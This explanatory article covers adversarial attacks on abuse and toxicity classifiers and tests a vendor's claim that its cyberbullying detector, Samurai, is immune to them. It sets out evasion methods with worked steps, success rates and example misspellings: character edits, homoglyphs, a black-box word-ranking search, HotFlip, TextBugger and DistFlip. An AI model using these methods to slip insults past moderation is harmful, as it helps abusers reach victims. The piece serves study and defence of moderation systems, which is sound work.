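# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and claims that cyberbullying detectors are immune to them

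## How a text classifier detects abuse and what an attack on it is

Text classifiers are programs that sort texts into categories, such as spam and not spam. Social media platforms and news publishers run them over comments that are too numerous for human moderators to read. An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a deliberate change to a text that makes the program err but doesn't change how people read the text. For example, someone might try to get an insult past the program by misspelling it, swapping one letter for a look-alike, or using a synonym. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers had found such evasions for the classifiers inside spam filters by 2004. Yet a 2018 technical report listed immunity to adversarial attacks among the features of Samurai, a commercial cyberbullying detector. Whether any detector could be immune depends on how detectors reach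 their decisions and on what "attack" and "immunity" cover.

### From message to flag

A classifier first splits a message such as "You are an idiot" into tokens, the units the model reads, in a step called tokenisation. In the simplest systems the tokens are whole words, and the program looks each one up in its vocabulary, a fixed list of words and their numbers. Newer language models break rare words into shorter pieces instead. The model uses the numbers to compute a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the system flags the message, which may mean hiding it or passing it to a moderator.

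The best-known scoring service is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered for free since 2017 and will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score, which is 0.9 in the worked example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. The website then decides what to do with the comment. Coral's comment software, Talk, had a default threshold of 0.8, so a comment scoring 0.9 would have exceeded it.

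The meaning of a Perspective score is disputed. Perspective's documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, describes it as a probability, so a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that eight people in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section, and the scores match neither the severity of a comment nor the share of people who object to it. The review also found that researchers chose their thresholds study by study and often did not report them. It is safer to treat the score as a rough ranking and the threshold as a researcher's choice.

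A toy classifier, small enough to work by hand, shows the whole path:

score = sigmoid(bias + sum of the word weights)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The bias, the starting value before any word's weight is added, is −1. The word "idiot" has a weight of +3. Every other word has a weight of 0, and so does any string of letters missing from the vocabulary. The threshold is 0.5.

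For "You are an idiot" the sum is −1 + 3 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88, so the toy classifier flags the message. If an attacker adds one letter to make "idiiot", the word is no longer in the vocabulary and its weight is 0. The sum drops to −1 and the score to 0.27, the same as for "See you tomorrow".

Perspective behaved much like this in its first weeks. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) entered a comment about climate change that ended in "you're an idiot" and got a score of 84%. With "idiiot" the score was 20%. They also noticed that most misspelt and random words received the same score, 34%. This looks like the equivalent of the toy's 0.27, the score the model gives when it has no useful evidence about a word. Unlike in the toy, a word's contribution in a modern model depends on its neighbours, and a misspelling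 that breaks into familiar pieces may keep some trace of the original. But unknown words still cause problems for some detectors. In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested a model built on Word2Vec, a fixed table of numbers for known words, and every character change they tried on it produced a token that the table lacked.

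### Misses and false alarms

A classifier also errs when nobody is attacking it. Four messages are enough to show how the toy does so.

| Message | Toy score | Flagged? | People read it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | 0.88 | yes | abusive |
| You are a moron | 0.27 | no | abusive |
| You are not an idiot | 0.88 | yes | harmless |
| See you tomorrow | 0.27 | no | harmless |

Recall is the share of truly abusive texts that the classifier flags. Here it is one out of two, because "moron" has no weight. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly abusive. It is also one out of two, because "You are not an idiot" is a false positive, a harmless text that the classifier flags. Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. At 0.2 the toy classifier flags all four messages, which raises recall to 100% but makes "See you tomorrow" a second false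 positive.

Real detectors show the same trade-off. Juarez and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, which had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.51 on Instagram comment threads. About 90% of its flags were correct, but it missed about half of the bullying even in unaltered text. CyberBERT, a language model tuned for this task, had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.73.

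### Toxicity, hate speech and cyberbullying

Those figures depend on what "truly abusive" means, which product descriptions often leave unclear. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Under the definition on the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page, hate speech attacks or demeans a person or group because of who they are, for example their religion, ethnicity or gender, though international law has no universal definition. Cyberbullying requires a victim and, by most definitions, repetition. Hinduja and Patchin (2020), in *Cyberbullying*, define it as "willful and repeated harm" inflicted through electronic devices.

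"You are an idiot", sent once to a stranger, is toxic, but it is not hate speech because it does not refer to anyone's identity. It becomes cyberbullying when the same classmates send it to the same girl every evening. In the survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat this repetition as the main dividing line and conclude that analysing single utterances is not enough. *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text* (2018) describes critics' objection to this criterion, which is that one humiliating post can cause lasting distress if many people share it, and notes that some definitions require neither repetition nor an imbalance of power.

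Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, compared how common aggression and cyberbullying were in a set of tweets. They used a classifier to pick out aggressive tweets, showed annotators the surrounding threads, and asked about the five properties in the title. Of the 5,537 tweets in the final set, 74.8% were aggressive and 0.7% were cyberbullying. A perfect detector of aggression would therefore have had a precision of less than 1% as a detector of cyberbullying on those tweets. The annotators agreed poorly on the bullying label, so 0.7% is a rough figure, but only a very large error would make the two rates similar.

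*Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022) argues that detecting bullying ideally requires the full history of the conversation. A product that scores one message at a time is therefore essentially a toxicity classifier, whatever it is called. Most published attacks target the scoring of individual texts, and a detector that adds up these scores over a conversation inherits their errors.

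### A definition of attack

Write s(x) for the score of a text x, t for the threshold, and A(x) for the allowed changes, meaning all the texts that the attacker is assumed able to turn x into. Given an abusive text x, the attacker looks for a text x′ such that:

- x′ belongs to A(x);
- s(x′) < t, so the classifier does not flag it;
- people still read x′ as abusive.

With x = "You are an idiot", t = 0.5 and one added letter allowed, "You are an idiiot" meets all the conditions.

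Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, generalize the definition to a goal plus a set of constraints. An image can be changed invisibly, but any two different strings are visibly different, so the constraints have to specify which differences are acceptable. Morris and colleagues list four kinds: the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original letter by letter, or show no sign of tampering. The constraints that matter depend on the attacker. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs the text to be grammatical, while a bully mostly needs to preserve the meaning, because the target of "You are an idiiot" can notice the extra letter and still feel insulted. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a similar case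 in which a harasser wants to get a compromising photograph past a filter. The picture must still clearly show the victim, but it can look altered.

The condition about readers rules out some changes that lower the score. Adding, dropping or replacing one letter in "idiot", or swapping two neighbouring letters, can produce 285 different strings. None of them has a weight in the toy classifier, so they all bring the score down to 0.27. But one of them is "idiom", and "You are an idiom" is hardly an insult. Readers cope well with most small misspellings, though. In an experiment in *HotFlip* (2017), people sorted news texts by topic with a median accuracy of 87.49% on clean texts and 85.71% on texts with altered characters, all of which had fooled the paper's classifier. These figures are only a rough guide to how well readers understand misspelled insults. Swapping whole words is riskier for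 the attacker, since a new word can easily change the meaning.

The definition also assumes that the attacker starts from a given text x. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which attackers may write anything that carries the content they want. Bullies usually have that freedom. Someone whose "idiot" has been blocked can write "moron" instead, or a sentence with no insulting word at all, so a test that only alters existing messages will understate what bullies can do.

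### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and at most can send in texts and look at the output. Grey-box attackers are in between. With the toy classifier, a white-box attacker sees from the weights that only "idiot" raises the score, and changes that word. A black-box attacker can find the same weak point by leaving out one word at a time. Without "are" the score stays at 0.88, and without "idiot" it falls to 0.27.

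Hosseini and colleagues had only the scores on a public demonstration page. Users of a live platform may see less, perhaps only whether a comment appeared, and the platform can also limit how often they try. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking people after several failures. But they also found that a spelling that lowered the score in one phrase was likely to lower it in others, so attackers could compile a dictionary of working spellings, and anyone who copied from it would need no trial and error.

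An adaptive attack is one that takes the defence into account. Suppose the operator of the toy classifier adds a spelling corrector that turns "idiiot" back into "idiot". The score returns to 0.88, and an attacker who doesn't know about the corrector fails. An attacker who does can look for a spelling that the corrector leaves alone or repairs wrongly. For example, "idot" is one letter away from both "idiot" and "dot", so the corrector could choose the wrong word. This attacker does not need the model's weights, so an adaptive attack can still be black-box in other respects. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, requires the attack to come after the defence is completely specified, with no limits except those in the stated assumptions about the attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) considers results against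 attackers who are unaware of the defence useful only as a sanity check. These requirements are strict because, as NIST notes, researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them.

Attackers can also aim for the opposite error and get harmless text flagged. In this case, x is harmless and scores below t, and x′ scores t or more although people still read it as harmless. The toy classifier makes this error on any harmless sentence that mentions "idiot". "He called me an idiot" scores 0.88, so the filter flags the person who reports the insult. Negation had a similar effect on Perspective in 2017, when the climate comment still scored 73% after Hosseini and colleagues changed its ending to "you're not an idiot". Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, found the service still vulnerable to negated insults. This attack is harder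 for a bully than evasion because it requires some influence over what the victim writes. It still matters for defences, because a filter that reacts to anything resembling an insult is easier to trick into flagging harmless text.

### Immunity as a universal claim

A classifier is immune if no attack on it succeeds. In the notation above, this means that for every abusive text x, no x′ in A(x) both scores below t and still reads as abusive to people. A single counterexample disproves immunity, so "You are an idiiot" shows that the toy classifier is not immune to one-letter changes. Immunity is much harder to support with evidence, because even after a thousand failed attacks, another spelling or another attacker might succeed.

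Taken literally, the claim of immunity is even stronger than a claim of perfect recall. If leaving a text unchanged counts as an allowed change, then every abusive message the classifier misses is already a counterexample. The toy classifier misses "You are a moron", so it is not immune. Researchers usually separate ordinary errors from successful attacks by attacking only texts that the classifier first gets right. The attack success rate is the share of those texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

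Whether the claim is true depends on A(x). If an attacker may add words around "You are an idiot" but may not change the sentence itself, the toy classifier is provably immune, because no word has a negative weight and the sum cannot fall below 2. It is no longer immune if the attacker may also add one letter to the sentence. Measured results depend on A(x) too. When Morris and colleagues tightened the rules on meaning and grammar in an existing synonym-swapping attack, without changing its search procedure, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A vendor could therefore report a high or low attack success rate for the same product by choosing the rules.

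Avoiding machine learning does not prevent evasion either. Gilmer and colleagues point out that hand-written rules can also be fooled, and a plain list of banned words misses "idiiot" for the same reason the toy classifier does. Lowering the toy classifier's threshold to 0.2 would make evasion impossible, because its minimum score is 0.27, but it would then flag every message.

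## The Samurai report and its claim of immunity

The claim appears in *Cyberbullying Detection* (2018), a technical report that Ptaszyński, Leliwa, Piech and Smywiński-Pohl published through the computer science department of AGH University in Kraków. They aimed to build a carefully labelled set of social media posts and measure Samurai's performance on it. They also list features that Samurai's makers attribute to the system, including "The immunity for adversarial attacks". For this feature they cite Hosseini and colleagues, who had got misspelled insults past Perspective the year before.

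Samurai's makers were closely involved in the study. Samurai belongs to a Polish company, then called Fido and later Samurai Labs. Leliwa is the company's co-founder and director of AI research, according to a Polish magazine interview, Wroczyński and Leliwa (2020), *Sztuczna inteligencja dla bezpieczeństwa najmłodszych* ("Artificial intelligence for the safety of the youngest"). The technical report carries a sponsorship disclaimer, and the company supplied its own results for Samurai and analysis of the errors. This is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but the immunity claim is part of the product description, not a measured result.

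### How Samurai processes a message

Samurai first tries to restore a message to plain, correct English, then applies hand-written grammar rules to it. The fullest account is a patent, Wroczynski and Leliwa's *System and method for detecting undesirable and potentially harmful online behavior* (2021). Patents can cover versions of a system that haven't been built, so the 2018 system may have lacked some of the parts described below, but it had the same stages in the same order.

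In the patent, normalisation only means putting the text into a standard format. It converts character codes, strips web markup, expands "you're" to "you are" and cuts any run of three or more identical letters to two, since no English word has three in a row.

The correction stage then repairs the words. One module looks for a close dictionary match for a misspelled word and can take into account which keys are neighbours on a keyboard. Another joins the letters of "s t u p i d" and splits "youarestupid" into separate words. Other modules restore letters that the writer has replaced with asterisks and decode leetspeak, in which digits and symbols replace the letters they resemble, so that "1 h4t3 y0v" becomes "I hate you". The correction stage runs twice by default, which helps it undo combinations of these tricks.

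Transformation turns correct English into more explicit English. It replaces euphemisms with blunt words, removes fillers such as "lol", and replaces the film title "John Tucker Must Die" with the words "movie title" so that the title doesn't look like a threat.

Samurai looks for abuse only after that. Its rule for a direct insult requires a reference to the person addressed, an abusive expression, and a grammatical link between the two, as in "You are an idiot." If the rule matches, further rules check for anything that would exempt the sentence, such as a negation or a quotation. Samurai mostly uses machine learning for small tasks within this rule-based process. For blackmail, for instance, rules find the demand and the threatened consequence, and a trained classifier classifies the consequence. The model for sexual content is an exception and relies almost entirely on a trained classifier.

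In the patent, Wroczynski and Leliwa present this design as a remedy for the weaknesses of detectors that learn from labelled examples. They call those detectors "vulnerable to adversarial attacks", citing typos, changed word boundaries and added friendly words, and say a system "greatly reducing or even eliminating" such drawbacks would be desirable. Samurai has modules for typos and for word boundaries. Friendly words should also have less effect than in a model that weighs every word in the message, because the insult rule matches a grammatical pattern that a compliment in the next sentence doesn't break. But the rules for classifying a sentence as harmless also take the neighbouring sentences into account. One of the patent's examples of harmless text is "at first, i thought you are an idiot, but i was totally wrong". A bully who knows about these rules could try adding a retraction that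 the victim will take as sarcasm.

The design also depends heavily on the correction stage. To save time, each detection model first runs a fast filter, usually for keywords, and drops any text that lacks them. This filter relies on the spelling already being correct. If the correction stage fails to restore "idiot", the sentence may never reach the grammar rules. A wrong correction can also cause the system to miss an insult. The patent gives an example of a supposedly successful correction in which "their a bunch of idiots" becomes "there are a bunch of idiots". The writer surely meant "they're". The correction removes the reference to the people being insulted, so the insult rule has no target to match.

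### The company's worked example

*AI Policy and Practice*, a slide deck by Tempska of Samurai Labs, shows how the system processes the message "ccant believ he sad ur an id10+". The first step corrects it to "i can not believe he said you are an idiot."

| Written | Restored | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | i | supplying the missing subject |
| ccant | can not | dropping a letter and expanding the contraction |
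| believ | believe | adding a letter |
| sad | said | noticing that a correctly spelled word doesn't fit |
| ur | you are | choosing "you are" over "your" |
| id10+ | idiot | reading 1 as i, 0 as o and + as t |

The repairs to "sad" and "ur" are the hardest. A spelling checker that only looks for unknown words would leave "sad" alone, and "ur" has two common meanings. In another of the patent's examples, "2 ur h0u$3" correctly becomes "to your house", so Samurai has to use context to choose the right meaning.

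Next, Samurai parses the restored sentence. It finds "you" as the subject, "are" as the linking verb, "an idiot" as the abusive expression, and no negation, so the insult rule matches. It then checks whether the surrounding text cancels the insult, and finds "he said", which marks reported speech, and "i can not believe", which may signal that the writer disagrees. The patent gives the final output as "no violence".

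That is the right answer, since the writer is complaining about an insult. But the sentence is a poor test of resistance to evasion, because a detector that couldn't read "id10+" at all would also let it through. The toy classifier from the previous section has no weight for "id10+", gives the message 0.27 and lets it through. To show that the disguise fails, the company would need to enter "ur an id10+" on its own and have Samurai flag it. Tempska instead uses the example to show that Samurai avoids false alarms where statistical systems raise them.

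The same example suggests a way around the system. "He said you are an idiot" is harmless when the writer is complaining about the insult, but a bully can send the victim the same words as a taunt. The patent does provide for reporting that an insult occurred inside a quotation, so an operator could choose to act on it. Testing would be needed to show whether quoted insults get through in practice.

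### The Formspring test

The data used to test Samurai came from Formspring, a question-and-answer site popular with teenagers. The posts had already been used in a machine learning competition on Kaggle, and Ptaszyński and colleagues had them relabelled without using the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. The relabelled set has 12,772 posts, of which 913 (about 7%) are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
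|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 770 | 143 | 913 |
| Harmless posts | 188 | 11,671 | 11,859 |

Precision is 770 out of 958 flags, or 0.804. Recall is 770 out of 913 harmful posts, or 0.843. The F1 score, which is high only if both are high, is 0.823. FastText, an open-source text classifier from Facebook, scored 0.486, and five unnamed commercial systems scored between 0.195 and 0.390.

Samurai's results are strong, and its lead is too large to be due to chance in sampling. But for several reasons, it is hard to say how much of that lead would remain on another site.

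One possible explanation for the gap is the set-up step. Before deploying Samurai for a client, the company asks what the client's community allows and switches detection rules on or off to match. In this test, someone who had seen the labelled test data stood in for the client, so their answers could have carried information about the labels into Samurai's settings. Real clients also know their own forums, so the step is not unrealistic, but a cleaner test would have used one set of posts for set-up and another for scoring. Switching rules on and off conveys much less information about the labels than training on them would, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

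Ptaszyński and colleagues consider the new labels more coherent than the old ones because every system they tested did better on them. That is some evidence, but labels can also become easier to predict for other reasons, such as annotators relying more on obvious insults. The report's dates also conflict. It says that annotation ended on June 30 but that the final labels were delivered on June 12. Readers therefore can't tell who had which labels when, which would be useful to know given the set-up step.

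The labels also apply to single posts, so the test doesn't measure whether Samurai can recognise a campaign against one person.

The authors also found that their results for Samurai differed from the company's own until they converted the HTML entities, which are codes that stand for characters in the source of a web page. An apostrophe, for example, may appear in raw data as `&#39;`. A reader of the finished page sees the same sentence either way, but converting the codes changed Samurai's results. Nobody intended this as an attack, and a bully may not be able to exploit it, because many sites would show the victim the code instead of the apostrophe. Still, it is the closest thing in the report to a test with altered text.

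### What the test implies about immunity

None of the reported experiments tests Samurai on text altered to fool it. They don't test the five commercial systems or fastText on such text either, so the comparison can't show that Samurai resists attacks better than they do. A high F1 score on ordinary posts may fall by a little or a lot under attack.

Taken literally, the claim of immunity is false by the report's own figures, because Samurai missed 143 of the 913 harmful posts, about 16%, when nobody was trying to evade it. Some of those posts may be mislabelled, but all 143 would have to be for the claim to be literally true. A bully can also learn from a message that got through and write more like it.

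The attack success rate on the 770 harmful posts that Samurai caught is unknown, and the report gives no way to estimate it. If it were zero, recall would stay at 84%. If half the attacks worked, Samurai would catch 385 of the 913 harmful posts, and recall would fall to 42%.

A more charitable reading is that the makers only meant the attack they cited. Hosseini and colleagues tried misspellings and a negated insult, and Samurai is built to handle both. Its correction stage is designed to turn "idiiot" back into "idiot", and its rules check for negation before they flag an insult. The patent includes a log entry in which the system changes "idi0t" to "idiot" and then reports a high level of violence. Samurai also caught most of the harmful Formspring posts, which are teenagers' everyday writing and presumably contain plenty of mistakes and slang.

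The narrow claim is plausible for many spellings, and the makers had good reason to think that Samurai would do better than Perspective had. But "immunity" covers every spelling of this kind, including ambiguous ones such as "idot". The report includes no check of the published misspellings, which the makers could have done in an afternoon. The design supports a more modest claim, that Samurai tries to undo common misspellings, split words and look-alike characters before it classifies a message. Finding out how often it succeeds would require measurement.

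### What the company claimed later

The company's later wording is mostly softer. *Samurai*, a summary in the EU's research database CORDIS of a project that ran from May to August 2019, describes a system that can block violent messages "even using misspellings, abbreviations, etc." It compares the system to an antivirus program. Antivirus programs need constant updates because attackers keep finding ways past them, and Samurai would likely need them for the same reason.

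An undated product page for Samurai, hosted on Netlify, has a section headed "Resistance to Adversarial Attacks". There the company writes that symbols, numbers, special characters and abbreviations are "often caught by Samurai", and that its AI adapts when the methods change. A test could support the claim that Samurai often catches them, but elsewhere on the page the company writes less carefully that Samurai "protects your communities from these adversarial attacks". It also gives examples of disguised usernames that the system can decode, such as "D34thToFurr1es" for "Death to furries". These examples show what kinds of disguise the company had in mind, but not how many disguises the system misses.

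The word "immunity" does not appear in either of these sources, the 2020 interview, the 2021 patent or Tempska's slides, and none of them reports a test on attacked text. The company continued the patent family, and Wroczynski and Leliwa were granted another patent under the same title in November 2022. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Samurai Labs* entry still listed the company as active in November 2025.

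The numbers in these later sources measure ordinary accuracy. In the interview, Wroczyński, the chief executive, said that Samurai misreads only four to six of every 100 cases. How good that rate is depends on what counts as a case. On the Formspring posts, a program that never flagged anything would be wrong about only seven in 100, and Samurai was wrong about fewer than three.

Claims about precision have a similar problem. Tempska reports 93% precision for a bot that used Samurai on Reddit. The Samurai product page gives 98%, which it also describes as "a rate of 2% false positives", but precision is the share of flags that are correct, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that are flagged. On Formspring, Samurai flagged 1.6% of the harmless posts, but almost 20% of its flags were wrong because harmless posts were much more common than harmful ones. The difference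 would be larger on a forum with less abuse. In early 2019, the company counted verbal aggression in 0.90% of comments on r/MensRights, one of the forums where the bot was active. At that rate, a detector with Samurai's Formspring error rates would be right in about a third of its flags. The bot's 93% therefore suggests a narrower target or stricter rules, and stricter rules usually miss more abuse. In any case, precision doesn't measure how much abuse a detector misses, so it can't show whether the detector resists evasion.

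The Reddit project was a real deployment, but it does not make up for the lack of an attack test. Its bot, James Walker, replied to personal attacks with friendly appeals, and the share of comments with verbal aggression on r/MensRights fell from 0.90% to 0.73%. But the bot posed as a human, and by Tempska's account it took eight months for anyone to expose it. People who don't know that a detector is reading their comments have no reason to disguise their insults. According to the patent, attacks are a particular problem when users know about the monitoring.

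When the version on the Samurai product page detects an abusive message, it notifies the sender, who can revise the message, delete it or send it anyway. The company reports that 76% of cyberbullies change their tone after such a prompt, and it may well make some people reconsider. But a determined bully can also use the prompt to see at once whether a new spelling evades detection, and a simple black-box attack needs no other feedback. If the company judges a change of tone by whether Samurai flags the next message, it would count a successfully disguised insult as an improvement.

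## Attacks that change characters

The attack that Samurai's makers cited alongside their claim of immunity uses misspelled insults. People easily read "idiiot" as "idiot", but a classifier works only from the numbers it looks up for each token, and a one-letter change can make those numbers completely different.

### What one changed letter does to the input

A whole-word model loses the information in a misspelled word that isn't in its dictionary, as the toy classifier does with "idiiot". Most misspellings of longer words have this effect, because a random edit rarely produces another word that the model knows. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that seven letters can form about eight billion strings, while a model's dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words.

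A word-piece model can split any misspelled word into pieces from its vocabulary, but those pieces may carry little information. Suppose the vocabulary contains "idiot", "id", "ot" and every single letter, and the model always takes the longest piece that fits, starting from the left. It keeps "idiot" as one piece but splits "idiiot" into four: "id", "i", "i" and "ot". In the training data, "id" also appears in "idea" and "ot" in "robot", so neither piece is much of a sign of abuse. The model can learn that the whole sequence is an insult only if its training data contains enough examples.

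A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. Computers store the Latin "a" as U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" as U+0430, and most fonts draw them identically. If someone writes "idiot" with a Cyrillic "о", the reader still sees the insult, but the word is not in the toy classifier's vocabulary, and the message scores 0.27. Homoglyphs can also disrupt detectors that split words into pieces. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a study of detectors of AI-written text, attributes the success of homoglyph attacks to the way they turn common pieces into rare or unknown ones.

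Which character changes fool a classifier depends on its tokeniser. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested VIPER, an attack that puts accents on letters, against toxic-comment classifiers built on two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa. VIPER fooled the RoBERTa classifier nearly every time but the BERT classifier only 8% of the time. BERT's tokeniser strips accents before it splits the text, so "ïdïot" becomes "idiot" again. RoBERTa's tokeniser works on the bytes that encode the text and keeps the accents. Similarly, RoBERTa treats "DemocRATs" as a new word, but the version of BERT in this test ignores capitals.

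*HotFlip* describes how easily one changed letter can also mislead models that read text letter by letter, even though these models don't rely on a fixed list of known words. Its news classifier built a numerical representation of each word from its letters. After "local" was changed to "loral", the known words with the closest representations were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the nearest five.

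### Searching for edits that work

Hosseini and colleagues took nine phrases from Perspective's demonstration page, with scores between 79% and 91%, and tried changes to the insulting words by hand until the scores fell. They doubled a letter in some words, as in "idiiot". Adding a dot in "st.upid" lowered one phrase's score from 86% to 2%, and swapping letters in "stuipd" lowered another's from 89% to 17%. All nine phrases ended at 20% or below.

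The nine successful examples were picked for demonstration, so they can't be used to estimate how often the attack succeeds. They show that evasion was possible and suggest that it was easy, since the researchers didn't look for the best edit to each phrase. The researchers also found that Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings of the toxic words, so an attacker had some reason to choose edits carefully.

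Later attacks automate the search. The usual black-box version goes like this:

1. Score the original text.
2. Remove each word in turn, score what remains, and rank the words by how far the score drops.
3. Make several altered versions of the top word, score the text with each, and keep the one that gives the lowest score.
4. If the text still scores at or above the threshold, move on to the next word in the ranking.

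The search ends when the score falls below the threshold, or when it runs out of words or permitted changes.

For example, if "stupid" has a weight of +2 in the toy classifier, "You are a stupid idiot" has a sum of −1 + 2 + 3 = 4 and a score of 0.98. Without "idiot" the score is 0.73, without "stupid" it is 0.88, and removing any other word changes nothing, so the attack edits "idiot" first. Changing it to "idiiot" lowers the score to 0.73, which is still over the threshold of 0.5, so the search moves on to "stupid". Changing that to "stuupid" lowers the score to 0.27, and the attack succeeds. If the attacker tries four versions of each of the two words, the whole search takes 14 queries: one for the original, five for the removals and eight for the edits.

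Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker chooses the words and edits deliberately. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked three toxicity classifiers they had trained themselves. Altering a random 10% of the words fooled the classifiers at most 1.4% of the time. Their white-box attack altered about as many words and succeeded between 82.5% and 94.8% of the time.

### HotFlip and the gradient

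An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid most of the trial and error. HotFlip does this for models that process text letter by letter, using the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to small changes in the input.

The model represents each character as a list with one entry for every character in its alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and the rest are 0. The loss J measures how wrong the model's output is, so the attacker wants to increase it. Changing character a to character b at some position lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

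∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where each term is the slope of the loss for that entry. If the slope at the last letter of "mood" were 0.9 for "P" and −0.2 for "d", changing "mood" to "mooP" would raise the loss by an estimated 1.1. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every character and picks the largest.

Using the gradient is faster than testing every change. A comment of 100 characters in an alphabet of 96 has 9,500 possible single-character replacements, and testing each would take a separate run of the model. The gradient gives an estimate of how much each one would raise the loss after one run forward and one backward. The estimates assume that the loss rises in a straight line, which it doesn't, so the change with the highest estimate may raise the loss less than estimated. When an attack requires several changes, HotFlip keeps a few promising sequences of changes at each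 step instead of only one.

*HotFlip* tested the method on a classifier that sorts news by topic. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a story about Soweto's centenary "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong topic for more than 90% of the texts.

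In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran HotFlip against a toxic-comment classifier they had trained on Wikipedia comments. When HotFlip kept ten sequences at each step, it had to change 4.5 characters on average to get a toxic comment past the classifier, compared with 56 for random changes. Comments full of repeated profanities, about 15% of the total, raised the average, and the others needed only about two changes.

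### DeepWordBug and TextBugger

Gao and colleagues designed DeepWordBug for attackers who can only submit texts and read the scores. It ranks words much as the search above does, though one of its methods replaces each word with the "unknown" token instead of removing it. It then edits the top-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting a letter. On eight datasets of news, reviews, spam and similar texts, the best versions cut the accuracy of a word-based model by an average of 68% and that of a letter-based model by 48%. The choice of edit made little difference to the word-based model because nearly all misspellings became the same unknown token.

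None of those datasets contained toxic comments, but Li and colleagues later tested DeepWordBug on some when they introduced their own attack, TextBugger. TextBugger first scores each sentence separately and skips those that the classifier labels harmless. For each important word, it then makes five altered versions and keeps the one that lowers the score most. Four of them change characters by inserting a space into the word, deleting an inner letter, swapping two inner letters, or replacing a letter with a look-alike or one from a neighbouring key. The fifth replaces the whole word with a related one. TextBugger used this option least often, so its results mostly reflect changes to characters.

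The two attacks had these success rates on Wikipedia comments:

| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% |

Perspective was by far the most accurate of the five systems on ordinary comments, yet TextBugger fooled it about as often as it fooled IBM's classifier and fastText. This is direct evidence that accuracy on ordinary comments does not imply resistance to attack. TextBugger altered fewer words than DeepWordBug on every system except Aylien's. On Perspective, it altered 5.6% of the words, or about three in a comment of average length.

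The altered texts remained readable. When Li and colleagues asked people to label film reviews and toxic comments, the participants correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. The researchers also reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version.

Some of the attacks required no access to the target. Li and colleagues altered comments to fool their own simple classifier, and 38.1% of those comments also fooled Perspective.

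### An attack learned by imitation

Gil and colleagues developed this idea of preparing attacks on a substitute. They first ran HotFlip against their own classifier on thousands of toxic comments and recorded every change it made. They then trained a second neural network, called DistFlip, on these records to predict which character to change next and what to change it to. DistFlip did not need gradients, and the most thorough version was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with a comparable number of changes.

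They tested that version on Perspective with 136 toxic comments. They sent each comment to Perspective only after the attack had altered it enough for their own classifier to score it below 0.5. The attack changed five characters per comment on average and lowered the mean Perspective score from 0.9 to 0.67. In one example, misspelling "asshole" as "assnole" lowered a comment's score from 0.96 to 0.48.

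The researchers reported that Perspective misclassified 42% of the altered comments. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain, and the 42% includes comments that only became uncertain. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed fewer of the altered comments. However, unlike TextBugger, the attack didn't use Perspective's scores to choose better edits, so a persistent attacker could probably have achieved a rate well above 42%.

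In a separate check, people judged 89.8% of the original toxic comments to be toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. That check used a different version of DistFlip that tends to make more changes, so the comments sent to Perspective were probably at least as readable.

### Spellings that people use

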